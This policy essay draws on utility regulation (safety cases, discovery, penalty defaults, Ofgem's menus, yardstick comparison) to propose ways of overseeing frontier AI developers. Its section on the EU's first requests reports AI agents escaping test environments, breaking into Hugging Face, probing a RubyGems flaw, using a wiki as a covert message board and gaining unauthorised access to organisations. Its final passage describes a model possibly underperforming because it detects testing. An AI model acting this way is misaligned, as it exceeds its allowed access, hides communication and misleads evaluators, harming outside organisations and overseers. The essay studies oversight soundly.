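A developer that had to persuade a regulator could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is the closest counterpart to a utility's opening filing. Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear sites, and it began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

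The argument starts from one claim and breaks it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives a novice no meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus. It might have to show that:

1. the model scores below a set level on laboratory tasks (test results);
2. the tasks include the steps that novices find hardest (trials with real novices);
3. the testers got the model's best performance (logs of attempts, hours and methods);
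4. the version they tested is the one on sale (release records).

If the third claim fails, the first gives very little assurance, because weak elicitation produces low scores. An official with no training in virology can still see which claims lack evidence and send the case back.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The example above uses the first argument, which is the easiest to test but is no longer available once the model can do the task.

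Safety cases can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared and checked it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. None of them had a reason to want the argument to fail. In a rate case, the industrial customers and the consumer advocate do have such a reason, and they can file a reply. Anthropic's proposal has a weaker version, in which the outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where it disagrees.

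### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

One objection to "proven safe" is that safety can't be proved in the way a cost can. A utility can document its costs with invoices, while a developer has test results for a system that may behave differently once it is in use. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Khan similarly points out that two of the risks in OpenAI's plan, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no agreed measurements. If the evidence is always inconclusive, and the developer loses whenever it is, the burden of proof has the same effect as a ban.

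The usual civil standard of proof doesn't fit either. Commissions generally ask what is more likely than not, and by that test a model with a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster would pass. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose that another month of testing would cost users and the developer $2 billion in lost benefits, and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion if one were coming. The month is worth it if the chance of disaster is above

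2 billion ÷ 1,000 billion = 0.2 percent.

No current test can distinguish a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.3 percent risk, so if a regulator demanded a figure, developers would have to invent one.

Brandeis's approach is a partial answer. Commissions stopped trying to determine what a company's property was worth and asked instead whether its spending had been reasonable. A regulator could likewise ask whether a careful developer, knowing what this one knew or should have known, would have released the model. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certification of a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a single test of one version. But AI regulators should not adopt prudence review's presumption that the company acted prudently, which would leave officials to raise serious doubt about a system they have hardly seen. Nor should they wait to review a release until after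 harm occurs, because a finding of imprudence is little use once a model has contributed to an epidemic.

Approval can also be partial. Commissions routinely grant part of what a utility asks for, and a developer that can't justify a general release may still be able to justify a narrow one. In the June dispute, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners four days before the department lifted the order completely.

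### Delay and deadlines

Requiring approval before release delays new models. A rate case often takes most of a year, by which time a developer may have replaced the model under review. The senators who wrote in August warned that customers who can't count on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is a serious objection to long or unpredictable reviews, but a weaker one to a short review with published rules. Customers keep the existing models while a new one is under review, as utility customers keep the old prices, so they go without only the improvement for a few weeks. The June order was so disruptive because it withdrew models that people were already using, without notice. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed reviews of up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later a condition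 of release in the United States, as Nguyen and colleagues describe.

But a short deadline is dangerous if the agency can't meet it, and utility law has the same weakness. Under section 205, the federal commission can suspend a rate increase for at most five months, after which the company may start charging it. In 2014 the commission split two to two over the results of a New England capacity auction, in which power plants are paid to be available, and the results took effect automatically. A federal court later held that it couldn't review them because the commission had never issued an order. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that parties can seek review after a deadlock. The harm from a rate increase is usually limited because the commission can order refunds when it finally decides. No comparable remedy exists for the release of an AI model, especially one whose weights anyone can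 download.

Khan objects to OpenAI's rule that a developer may release a model if its evaluation is late. The requirement would be weakest when evaluators were busiest, and developers would have little reason to want them well funded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Another protection from utility regulation would also suit AI. Many commissions don't start counting the review period until the company's filing is complete, so the company can't use up the time by answering slowly.

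Neither automatic approval nor automatic refusal after a missed deadline makes up for too few evaluators. Suppose an agency can evaluate 12 models a year and developers submit 20. Under automatic approval, eight models a year are released without evaluation. If models can't be released until the agency evaluates them, the backlog grows by eight a year and reaches 16 after two years, which is 16 months of work. Developers would then have a fair complaint, and the agency would come under heavy pressure to approve models without properly examining them.

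## Rules that force companies to disclose what they know

A company that carries the burden of proof has reason to file evidence that supports its request, but not evidence that undermines it. Utility law therefore adds information-forcing rules, which either require the company to disclose what it knows or disadvantage it for withholding information.

### Uniform accounts and required filings

In 1906 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission decide how railroads kept their books and forbade the railroads to keep any others. Utility regulators later adopted similar rules. Large American electric companies now follow a system of accounts set by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which gives each type of cost a number and a definition. Tree trimming along local power lines goes into account 593 with other upkeep of overhead lines. Lobbying goes into account 426.4, whose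 costs commissions normally keep out of customers' prices.

Each year the companies report these figures on FERC Form 1, which anyone can read. If one company spends $25 per customer on account 593 while four similar neighbours spend about $40, an analyst can ask why. The company may be neglecting its tree trimming or may have fewer trees to trim, and the form doesn't show which.

AI developers have no common standard for reporting test results. One developer's "test" may mean 50 attempts by a model with software tools, while another's means a single attempt without them. Until someone sets common definitions, officials can't compare two developers' results the way they compare two power companies' maintenance costs.

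When a utility asks for a price increase, it must also file a set of schedules called minimum filing requirements, which the commission specified before it knew what the company would argue. Florida's schedules cover the rate base, operating income, the cost of capital and how the company divides costs among customers, and a clerk can see if one is missing. But the list covers only what regulators thought to ask for in advance, so they also need a way to ask new questions.

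### A data request and what came of it

During a case, discovery lets utility regulators require a company to disclose what it knows. A company that defies a judge's order to answer may have its testimony struck out or lose the disputed point.

FERC used a similar power outside a rate case in 2002, while investigating the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. On 6 May it published memos that lawyers had written for the trading company Enron, which had given up its right to keep them secret. The memos described schemes, such as Death Star, in which Enron collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any.

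Two days later, FERC sent a data request to the companies that had sold wholesale power in the western states during the crisis. FERC described the schemes and told each company to admit or deny using them, in a sworn statement from a senior officer, within two weeks. On 4 June, it ordered four companies, including Avista and Williams, to show why they should keep the right to sell at market prices, because their answers seemed incomplete. A year later, it revoked Enron's right to sell at market prices and ordered some 40 companies to answer allegations that they had gamed the market.

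FERC asked the companies to admit or deny specific conduct, which left them little room for evasion. FERC could be that specific only because it already had Enron's memos.

### Testimony and candour

Lawyers usually help write a company's answers to data requests. On cross-examination, a witness has to answer questions without that help, and may name a colleague or a document that the written answers left out. A finance expert who calls a comparison company "unsuitable" may have to explain why they used it in another state last year.

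These tools depend on penalties for misleading the regulator. California's utility commission forbids anyone appearing before it to mislead it by a false statement or "artifice". In 2013 it fined Pacific Gas and Electric $14.35 million over a gas pipeline whose records were wrong. The company had known of the error for months before disclosing it on the eve of a public holiday, in a filing labelled as a routine correction. FERC imposed a harsher penalty in 2012, when it barred a JPMorgan subsidiary from selling power at market prices for six months because the company had given misleading information about its response to a request for bidding data.

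### Making silence costly

Courts apply default rules when a contract doesn't cover a point. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner noted that a default the better-informed party would dislike gives that party a reason to disclose what it knows without being asked. They called this a penalty default.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits, because it had no reason to know the mill would have to stop. A miller who stands to lose an unusual amount from a delay therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

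An AI regulator could set a similar default. It would assume that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and require strict safeguards, unless the developer files good evidence that it can't. Suppose those safeguards cost $30 million a year and testing the model costs $2 million. A developer that expects a good result will run the test and file the result. A developer with a bad result may withhold it but will still have to apply the safeguards, so the regulator gets the right outcome without seeing the result.

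A penalty default works only if staying silent costs a company at least as much as disclosing. If the only penalty for silence were a $1 million fine, the most California can impose for a violation, the developer with the bad result would save $29 million in the first year by paying the fine instead of disclosing it. A penalty default also covers only the dangers the regulator thought to list.

Publishing information is different from giving it to a regulator who must make a decision. A developer writes its public safety framework knowing that rivals, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it, and the developer can ignore their questions. Publishing helps hold a company to its promises, but it is a poor way to find out what the company would rather not disclose.

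### The report that South Carolina's regulators didn't get

South Carolina's regulators had most of the tools described above but still missed the most important document about the largest project they oversaw. South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), a subsidiary of SCANA, was building two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station with Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility. State law let SCE&G charge customers for the project before it was finished. It also required regular progress reports, such as SCE&G's *Quarterly Report to the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff* (2013). The Office of Regulatory Staff investigates utilities and appears before the state's Public Service Commission.

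In 2015 the owners had the engineering company Bechtel assess the project. According to *SCE&G moved to keep audit private before it was written*, Bechtel described reactor parts that could not be built as designed, a slipping schedule and disorganised contractors. An early draft of its report also estimated that the reactors would be more than a year late, but the final version, from February 2016, left out the schedule estimate.

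The article's title indicates that SCE&G had arranged for secrecy in advance. Because Bechtel worked through a law firm, SCE&G could claim attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In November 2016 the commission approved another $831 million in construction costs without having seen Bechtel's report.

Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt in March 2017, and the owners abandoned the reactors that July. They had spent more than $9 billion (Associated Press, 2018). SCANA's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, told legislators that autumn that the report was confidential because it was meant for a possible lawsuit against Westinghouse. The Office of Regulatory Staff later disputed this in filings with the commission, arguing that the report was meant to assess what was wrong with the project (Greenville News, *SCE&G misled lawmakers about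 critical nuclear report, state agency says*).

Regulators did not obtain the report through discovery. Its existence became known as executives testified to legislators, who threatened a subpoena. Santee Cooper then gave a copy to the governor, who released it over SCANA's objections.

Getting the rest was slow. In 2018 SCE&G handed over a hard drive holding roughly 1.4 million pages, all marked confidential, along with a 49-page list of documents it was withholding as privileged, according to The State's *SCE&G wants to keep secret 1.4 million pages*. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff also joined a lawsuit against the company, and a transcript it posted lists its lawyer among those present at a sworn deposition. The privilege claim over Bechtel's work eventually failed because SCE&G's own lawyers had publicly shared the report with regulators, as The Post and Courier's *SCE&G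 lost a battle to keep a critical audit* explains.

SCE&G raised its rates nine times to pay for the reactors, and customers had paid about $2 billion by the time it abandoned the project. Customers will pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years under the deal the commission approved in December 2018, when Dominion Energy took over SCANA.

According to Courthouse News, prosecutors said Marsh learned in 2016 that the project was late and its tax credits were at risk, and withheld this from regulators. Marsh pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and received two years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former SCANA CEO Sentenced to Two Years for Defrauding Ratepayers*. Blythewood Online's *Final VC Summer executive sentenced* reports that Marsh also received a $5 million penalty and that Stephen Byrne, SCE&G's chief operating officer, received 15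 months in prison. Two Westinghouse executives were also convicted, and one, Jeffrey Benjamin, went to prison for a year and a day. Westinghouse paid $21.25 million to help low-income customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*. These penalties may deter other executives, but they recovered very little of the money.

SCE&G maintained that the report was no "smoking gun", and its lawyer said government watchdogs deserved much of the blame (Associated Press, 2018). The company was partly right, because regulators already knew about some of the problems, and the commission had granted its requests so regularly that it might have approved the next one anyway. But an opponent with the report could have questioned executives under oath about each problem Bechtel found, and nobody had that chance while stopping the project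 could still have saved customers money.

### Asking for documents you don't know exist

A regulator can't request the Bechtel report by name if it doesn't know the report exists, so the usual solution is to ask by subject. The regulator could have demanded every assessment since January 2015 of when the reactors would be finished, including drafts and slides, whether it came from inside or outside the company. It could also have required a privilege log, which lists the date, author and subject of each document that a company withholds. An entry reading "Bechtel, project assessment" would have given the regulator enough information to challenge the withholding before a judge.

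Privilege protects communications with lawyers, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. Regulators could therefore have asked SCE&G for the earliest and latest completion dates that anyone had given its managers, whether or not they could get the report. But a broad request can produce too much paper, as the 1.4 million pages show. A small office can take months to find the ten pages that matter.

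A frontier developer could commission a safety assessment through a law firm in the same way. It could also run three tests of a model's virus-related abilities and mention only two. An official should learn about the third by asking for every test of that ability, including abandoned ones, rather than for "the evaluation report". Legislators could go further by requiring developers to file all outside safety assessments, whoever commissioned them.

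A whistleblower can tell officials what to ask for. At SCE&G, a finance executive complained about the company's cost figures in a 2016 voicemail to a counterpart at Santee Cooper, but the voicemail became public only in 2018. The EU's AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists it alongside a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. New York's attorney general also has a portal for tech workers. California's AI law protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's AI law.

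An employee who tips off a regulator doesn't need to risk copying a document, because its title and date are enough for the regulator to make a precise request. But the tip is much less useful if the office that receives it has no power to demand the document.

### What frontier developers must tell officials

Most of the American duties bring officials a document without giving them a right to ask about it.

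| Duty | What officials receive | Can they ask for more? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (California, New York) | The same text the public reads | No set procedure |
| Confidential risk summary (California, New York) | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use, without the data | Neither law requires the data |
| Incident report (California) | Date, reason for reporting and short description, within 15 days | No power to require a follow-up |
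| Incident report (New York) | Report within 72 hours | Perhaps, if the office writes such a rule |
| Registration (New York) | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | A contact person must receive inquiries |
| EU serious-incident report | Relevant information, "without undue delay" | Yes, through a formal request |
| EU request for information | Whatever documents and facts the Commission specifies | Yes, backed by fines |
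| EU model evaluation | Access to the model itself | Yes, by running further tests |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's framework and transparency-report duties are identical to California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is twelve days shorter, which helps in an emergency. But for understanding what went wrong, the right to ask follow-up questions matters more than getting the report sooner.

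The gaps in California's law are better documented. Three of its four types of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred already, according to proposed amendments that appear alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments that the developer chose to make, so a developer that investigates less has less to report. California's Justice Department has general investigative powers, but the office that receives the reports can't order a technical investigation.

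LawAI proposes letting that office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. These powers are close to those of a utility commission. The proposal may have a chance of being adopted, because the governor has ordered state officials to recommend changes to the law.

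New York's position is less clear. The state planned to start registering developers in November, before enforcement begins in January (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The *Large frontier developer disclosure* section of New York's General Business Law requires each developer to name a person responsible for receiving inquiries, but it sets no deadline for answering them and no penalty for a poor answer. The state's AI oversight office could try to fill that gap by rule.

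The EU can fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to its model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

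### The EU's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

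By then regulators had a specific event to ask about. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 AI agents were involved, about 700 of them in the attack. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not formally report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. Outside researchers revealed that incident in September and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks.

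Accounts conflict about another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it.

Developers have some room to decide what to report because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" fits cyberattacks badly. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, certain breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the Hugging Face break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. Reporting duties would be harder to avoid if they listed observable events, such as a model getting past its developer's controls, and let the regulator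 judge how serious they were.

Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and OpenAI voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

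On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. If they are right, the office's strongest powers don't cover the internal models it most needs to ask about.

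Still, this is the closest any AI regulator has come to discovery. Officials found voluntary answers inadequate, so they asked specific questions, and they can impose penalties if the replies are false. Unlike a rate case, the process has no opposing expert to read the replies and tell officials what is missing.

### Who may read the answers

Protective orders let opposing experts read a utility's trade secrets but use the documents only in that case. Anyone who leaks them risks exclusion or punishment by a court. The public gets a version with the secrets blacked out. An opponent who thinks the company has hidden too much can ask the judge to remove the confidentiality label.

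New York instead exempts incident reports from its public-records law. That keeps them from journalists and rivals, but it also leaves independent experts with no right to see them. If the office's staff misunderstand a report, nobody outside the office and the developer will be able to notice.

The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than in electricity. A useful incident report explains how a model escaped its controls, which others could copy. A detailed virus test shows which steps a model can help with. A leaked fuel contract may lose a utility money, but a leaked safety report could help someone hurt people, and punishing the expert who leaked it wouldn't undo the damage. Developers may also write more frankly when they don't expect to be quoted.

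These are good reasons to keep such reports off the internet, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a few vetted experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced the same problem with plants' security plans. It can let an opponent's representatives see protected details if they need them for the case and pass a background check. An AI regulator could do the same, perhaps in a secure room. It should also make developers justify secrecy for each document, since a company allowed to mark everything confidential has little reason not to, as SCE&G showed. Confidentiality could end for some documents once the developer has fixed the flaw they describe.

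Too much secrecy can also leave other developers exposed. If a model escapes through a flaw in widely used testing software, California may tell the federal government. But LawAI notes that the law doesn't authorise the state to share the report with another developer using the same software, and only arguably lets it tell other states. LawAI suggests confidential alerts to the developers at risk.

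States could also share reports with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Officials could then compare what a developer told each state, much as lawyers compare a utility expert's testimony across rate cases. But every recipient is another target for hackers, and a state whose public records law has weaker exemptions might have to release the reports. LawAI would therefore limit sharing to agencies with equivalent protections.

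If a developer gives California only a date and a two-line description, sharing that report will give other states no more detail. Reports from the EU may be more informative, because officials there can demand the details, and Article 78(5) of the AI Act gives them a way to share what they learn with their American counterparts.

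## Incentives that lead companies to reveal what they know

Even when the law compels a company to answer a regulator's questions, the company decides how to word its answers. The regulator can also learn from what the company chooses, by offering it two or more sets of terms designed so that its best option depends on the facts it would rather keep to itself.

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out such terms for a monopoly whose costs the regulator can't see. The regulator first announces the price and subsidy that will follow from each possible cost report, and the company then reports its cost. A company that reports a high cost may charge more, but it will sell less and typically receive a smaller subsidy. Baron and Myerson set the amounts so that the company gains nothing by exaggerating its cost.

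In their model the company could not change its costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1986, so their regulator faced hidden action as well as hidden information. They proposed offering the company a menu of contracts.

### A menu with two contracts

Suppose a regulator needs a company to run a service but doesn't know whether the work will cost it $80 million or $110 million. Contract A pays the company a fixed $100 million. Contract B repays the company's audited cost plus $5 million.

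| Company's cost | Profit under A | Profit under B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $5 million | A |
| $110 million | −$10 million | $5 million | B |

Each company picks the contract that suits it, and the regulator learns which kind of company it has.

The regulator pays for this knowledge by letting the efficient company keep $20 million, which economists call an information rent. It has to, because the efficient company could otherwise pretend to be the expensive one. A single fixed price would have to be at least $110 million for the expensive company to accept the work, and at that price the efficient company would keep $30 million instead of $20 million.

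The regulator could cut contract A to $86 million and the efficient company would still take it, because it would make a profit of $6 million instead of the $5 million it would make under B. But a company with costs of $90 million, which would have taken A at the old price, would now take B. Under B, customers repay every dollar the company spends, so it has no reason to hold its costs down to $90 million. A regulator therefore has to accept some excess profit or some waste.

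In Laffont and Tirole's full solution, the company chooses from a long menu of contracts by announcing the cost it expects, and then bears a share of any overrun. A company that announces a lower cost bears a larger share, and the most efficient company bears the whole overrun. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites William Rogerson's result that a menu of just two contracts captures at least three-quarters of the benefit of the best possible menu, under some simplifying assumptions. It also notes that American telephone companies under price caps, which resemble contract A, charged less on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. Efficient companies may have preferred the caps, which could explain some of the difference.

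Menus have two known weaknesses. First, a fixed payment rewards a company for cutting quality as well as waste, which is dangerous when customers can't judge quality before they buy. Second, a company that takes contract A reveals to the regulator that its costs are low. If it expects a lower offer next time as a result, it may prefer contract B, with its comfortable budget. The menu works only if the regulator can promise not to use what it learns against the company.

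### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, used a menu of this kind for more than a decade. It sets each network company's spending allowance years in advance and lets the company keep part of anything it doesn't spend. A company can therefore profit by inflating its spending forecast. In 2004 Ofgem introduced the Information Quality Incentive (IQI) to make honest forecasts more profitable than inflated ones.

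The 2014 version for local electricity networks had three parts, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described in *British Gas Trading Limited*, an appeal it heard. First, Ofgem set the allowance as a weighted average, with a weight of 75 percent on its own estimate and 25 percent on the company's forecast. Second, the company kept a share of any underspending and bore the same share of any overspending, and this share was larger if its forecast was lower. Third, Ofgem added an upfront reward or penalty. The table shows the results for a company that expects to spend 100, when Ofgem's estimate is also 100.

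| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Gain or loss from spending 100 | Upfront reward or penalty | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment makes the honest forecast of 100 the company's best choice, whereas without it the company would do best by forecasting 130. But a company that exaggerates by 10 loses only 0.2, or 0.2% of its spending. The matrix for local gas networks penalised exaggeration no more heavily. A company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million received £12.1 million, according to Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). An accurate forecast would have earned it £12.4 million.

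A penalty this small could not outweigh other reasons to exaggerate. Ofgem based its estimates partly on the companies' own forecasts. If a forecast of 105 led Ofgem to raise its estimate from 100 to 101, the company in the table would earn about 2.2 instead of 1.7. The companies also had to file before Ofgem published the final matrix, so they couldn't calculate exactly how much they would gain by forecasting honestly.

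Over successive reviews, companies kept forecasting more than they went on to spend, even though accurate forecasts would have earned them more. Ofgem's *Decision* (2018) concluded from this that the IQI was not working as intended. In the price controls then under way, forecasts were as much as 23 percent above the costs companies had since come to expect. Ofgem accepted that part of the gap could be real savings, and nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the scheme. In the scheme's favour, the electricity companies whose first plans Ofgem had rejected cut £743 million from their second ones in 2014. But the cut can't be attributed entirely to the IQI, because Ofgem had just approved a rival group's plan early and rewarded that group with 2.5 percent of its spending.

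The 2014 review also showed how hard it is for a regulator to keep its promises. After the companies had filed, Ofgem decided they had underestimated the savings from smart-grid technology and overestimated how fast their input prices would rise. It lowered its estimates of their costs, which left every company still under review facing a penalty, about £290 million in total. Ofgem then softened the matrix, and the total fell to £3 million. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed, arguing that companies would expect the same leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trying if it removed every reward after they had filed. The CMA accepted that Ofgem could soften the matrix but found it had gone too far, because six of the 14 companies had beaten the cut-off when Ofgem's own method implied four. The ruling reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million,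 according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

Ofgem replaced the IQI with two simpler tools, which Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision* describes. The first lets a company keep a larger share of its savings when Ofgem can independently estimate its costs with more confidence. In an example from 2018, Ofgem could check 600 of a company's 1,000 in costs. The company would keep 50 percent of any savings on the 600 and nothing on the other 400, for an average of 30 percent. The second tool directly rewards or penalises a company for the quality of its plan. In the latest round, six of eight companies earned a reward, and the adjustments ranged from −0.118 to +0.118 percentage points of return on equity (Oxera (2025)). Ofgem still rewards good information, but it now relies more on its own judgement of the plan than on the company's choice from a menu.

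### Judging a company by its peers

Ofgem also came to rely more on comparing companies. Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 Draft Determinations* reports that Ofgem proposed raising its efficiency benchmark for the electricity networks' next price control from the 75th to the 85th percentile over three years.

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) explained how a regulator who doesn't know what a service should cost can base each company's price on the costs of similar companies. If three local monopolies have costs of £90, £100 and £110, and each must charge the average cost of the other two, the first charges £105 and earns £15, the second charges £100 and breaks even, and the third charges £95 and loses £15. Because a company's own costs don't affect its price, it keeps every pound it saves. Shleifer showed that identical companies would all cut costs to the efficient level, and that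 the method still works for different companies if the regulator can observe and adjust for the differences. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, uses a similar method, paying hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis.

If the company with costs of 110 serves mountain villages, though, its loss of 15 may reflect the terrain. Peers can also collude, perhaps without talking to each other. If all three let their costs drift up to 110, each is allowed to charge 110, nobody loses money and the managers have an easier life.

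*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) tested several versions in a laboratory, where participants set costs for imaginary companies. Prices were highest when the regulator used the cost of the single best performer. That rule gives the leader no reason to improve, since any saving immediately lowers its own price, and it makes collusion easy to sustain. Prices were lowest when a company's own costs were left out of its yardstick, as in the example above. An earlier experiment with companies of equal size had found that collusion outweighed this advantage, so the result may depend on the industry. The paper also describes mixed results from regulators' use of yardsticks for British water companies, Dutch energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses.

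Some industries have too few companies to compare. Britain has one gas transmission company, and in 2018 National Grid owned more than 70 percent of the electricity transmission sector by asset value. Ofgem gave this concentration as a reason to stop giving the best plans in those sectors early approval as a reward. It added that the electricity transmission companies do such different work that one company's costs are little help in judging another's.

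### Fryer's menu for AI developers

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal opinion article of 20 March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that governments should regulate AI with menus. He says current laws put much the same duties on every company and produce paperwork without revealing which companies are dangerous. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He reports that companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people did, because they feared lawsuits. His criticism also fits the American state laws better than the EU's, under which officials have since begun to ask developers specific questions.

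In a two-track version of the proposal, a developer could open its work fully to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules. Or it could keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Developers with something to hide would probably choose liability, and safe ones the auditor.

Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year, and a developer with a hidden danger would lose another $500 million when the auditor found it. A disaster would cost $20 billion. Each year, a safer developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, and a riskier developer has a 1 percent chance.

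| Developer | Yearly cost of audit track | Expected yearly cost of liability, if it can pay $20 billion | The same, if it can pay only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $10 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Riskier | $510 million | $200 million | $50 million |

If both developers could pay the full cost of the disaster, the safer one would choose the audit and the riskier one liability, as Fryer hopes. If neither could pay more than $5 billion, both would choose liability and the regulator would not learn which was safer. A menu works only when the company can pay for the failures it causes, and it may be unable to pay for the disasters that frontier AI laws address. The government could require insurance for the full $20 billion, but an insurer would need to know which developer was safer before it could set a premium.

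The regulator must also be able to measure the outcome afterwards. Under contract B, an accountant can add up what the company spent. A year without a disaster is almost no evidence that a developer is the safer kind, because the riskier kind also has a 99 percent chance of such a year. If a developer were initially thought equally likely to be either kind, ten years without a disaster would raise the probability that it was the safer kind from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. If a disaster happened, lawyers would still have to show which company's model contributed to it.

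The company must also know its own type. A utility has a fair idea of its costs, but a developer may sincerely believe that its risk is 0.1 percent when it is 1 percent. It would then choose the audit in good faith, and it would pass if the auditor made the same mistake. Its choice would show how confident it was, which is useful to know but a poor guide to the actual risk.

Another difficulty is what to do with a developer that chooses liability. A utility that takes contract B merely has high costs, whereas a developer that chooses liability would identify itself as riskier and then carry on without inspection. If officials responded by inspecting it, other risky developers would notice and choose the audit track, hoping the auditor would miss the problem. The penalty default in the previous section avoids much of this trouble, because a developer that doesn't disclose its test results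 has to apply strict safeguards from the start.

Menus suit smaller failures better. Outside testers can count how often they get past a model's safeguards, and a developer could afford a fine each time they succeed. Regulators might also ask developers to forecast the count and pay them for accuracy, provided the reward was larger than Ofgem's. The EU's serious-incident reports could eventually supply the figures for failures in actual use, though only for events that developers agree are serious.

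### Comparing developers on common tests

A regulator could instead borrow from yardstick competition and run the same tests on every frontier model, with the same software tools and number of attempts. This approach works better than a menu on all three counts. Officials get results before release, so they don't have to wait for harm. Developers don't need to know how dangerous their models are, since the tests may reveal this. And no one has to put a price on a catastrophe, because a bad result can lead to questions or stricter safeguards instead of a charge.

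Suppose four models complete between 39 and 44 percent of a set of virology tasks, and a fifth, from a developer of similar size, completes 12 percent. Its developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, or the model may be underperforming because it detects that it is being tested. Officials can't tell which from the score alone, but they can identify the model to investigate without relying on its developer's account.

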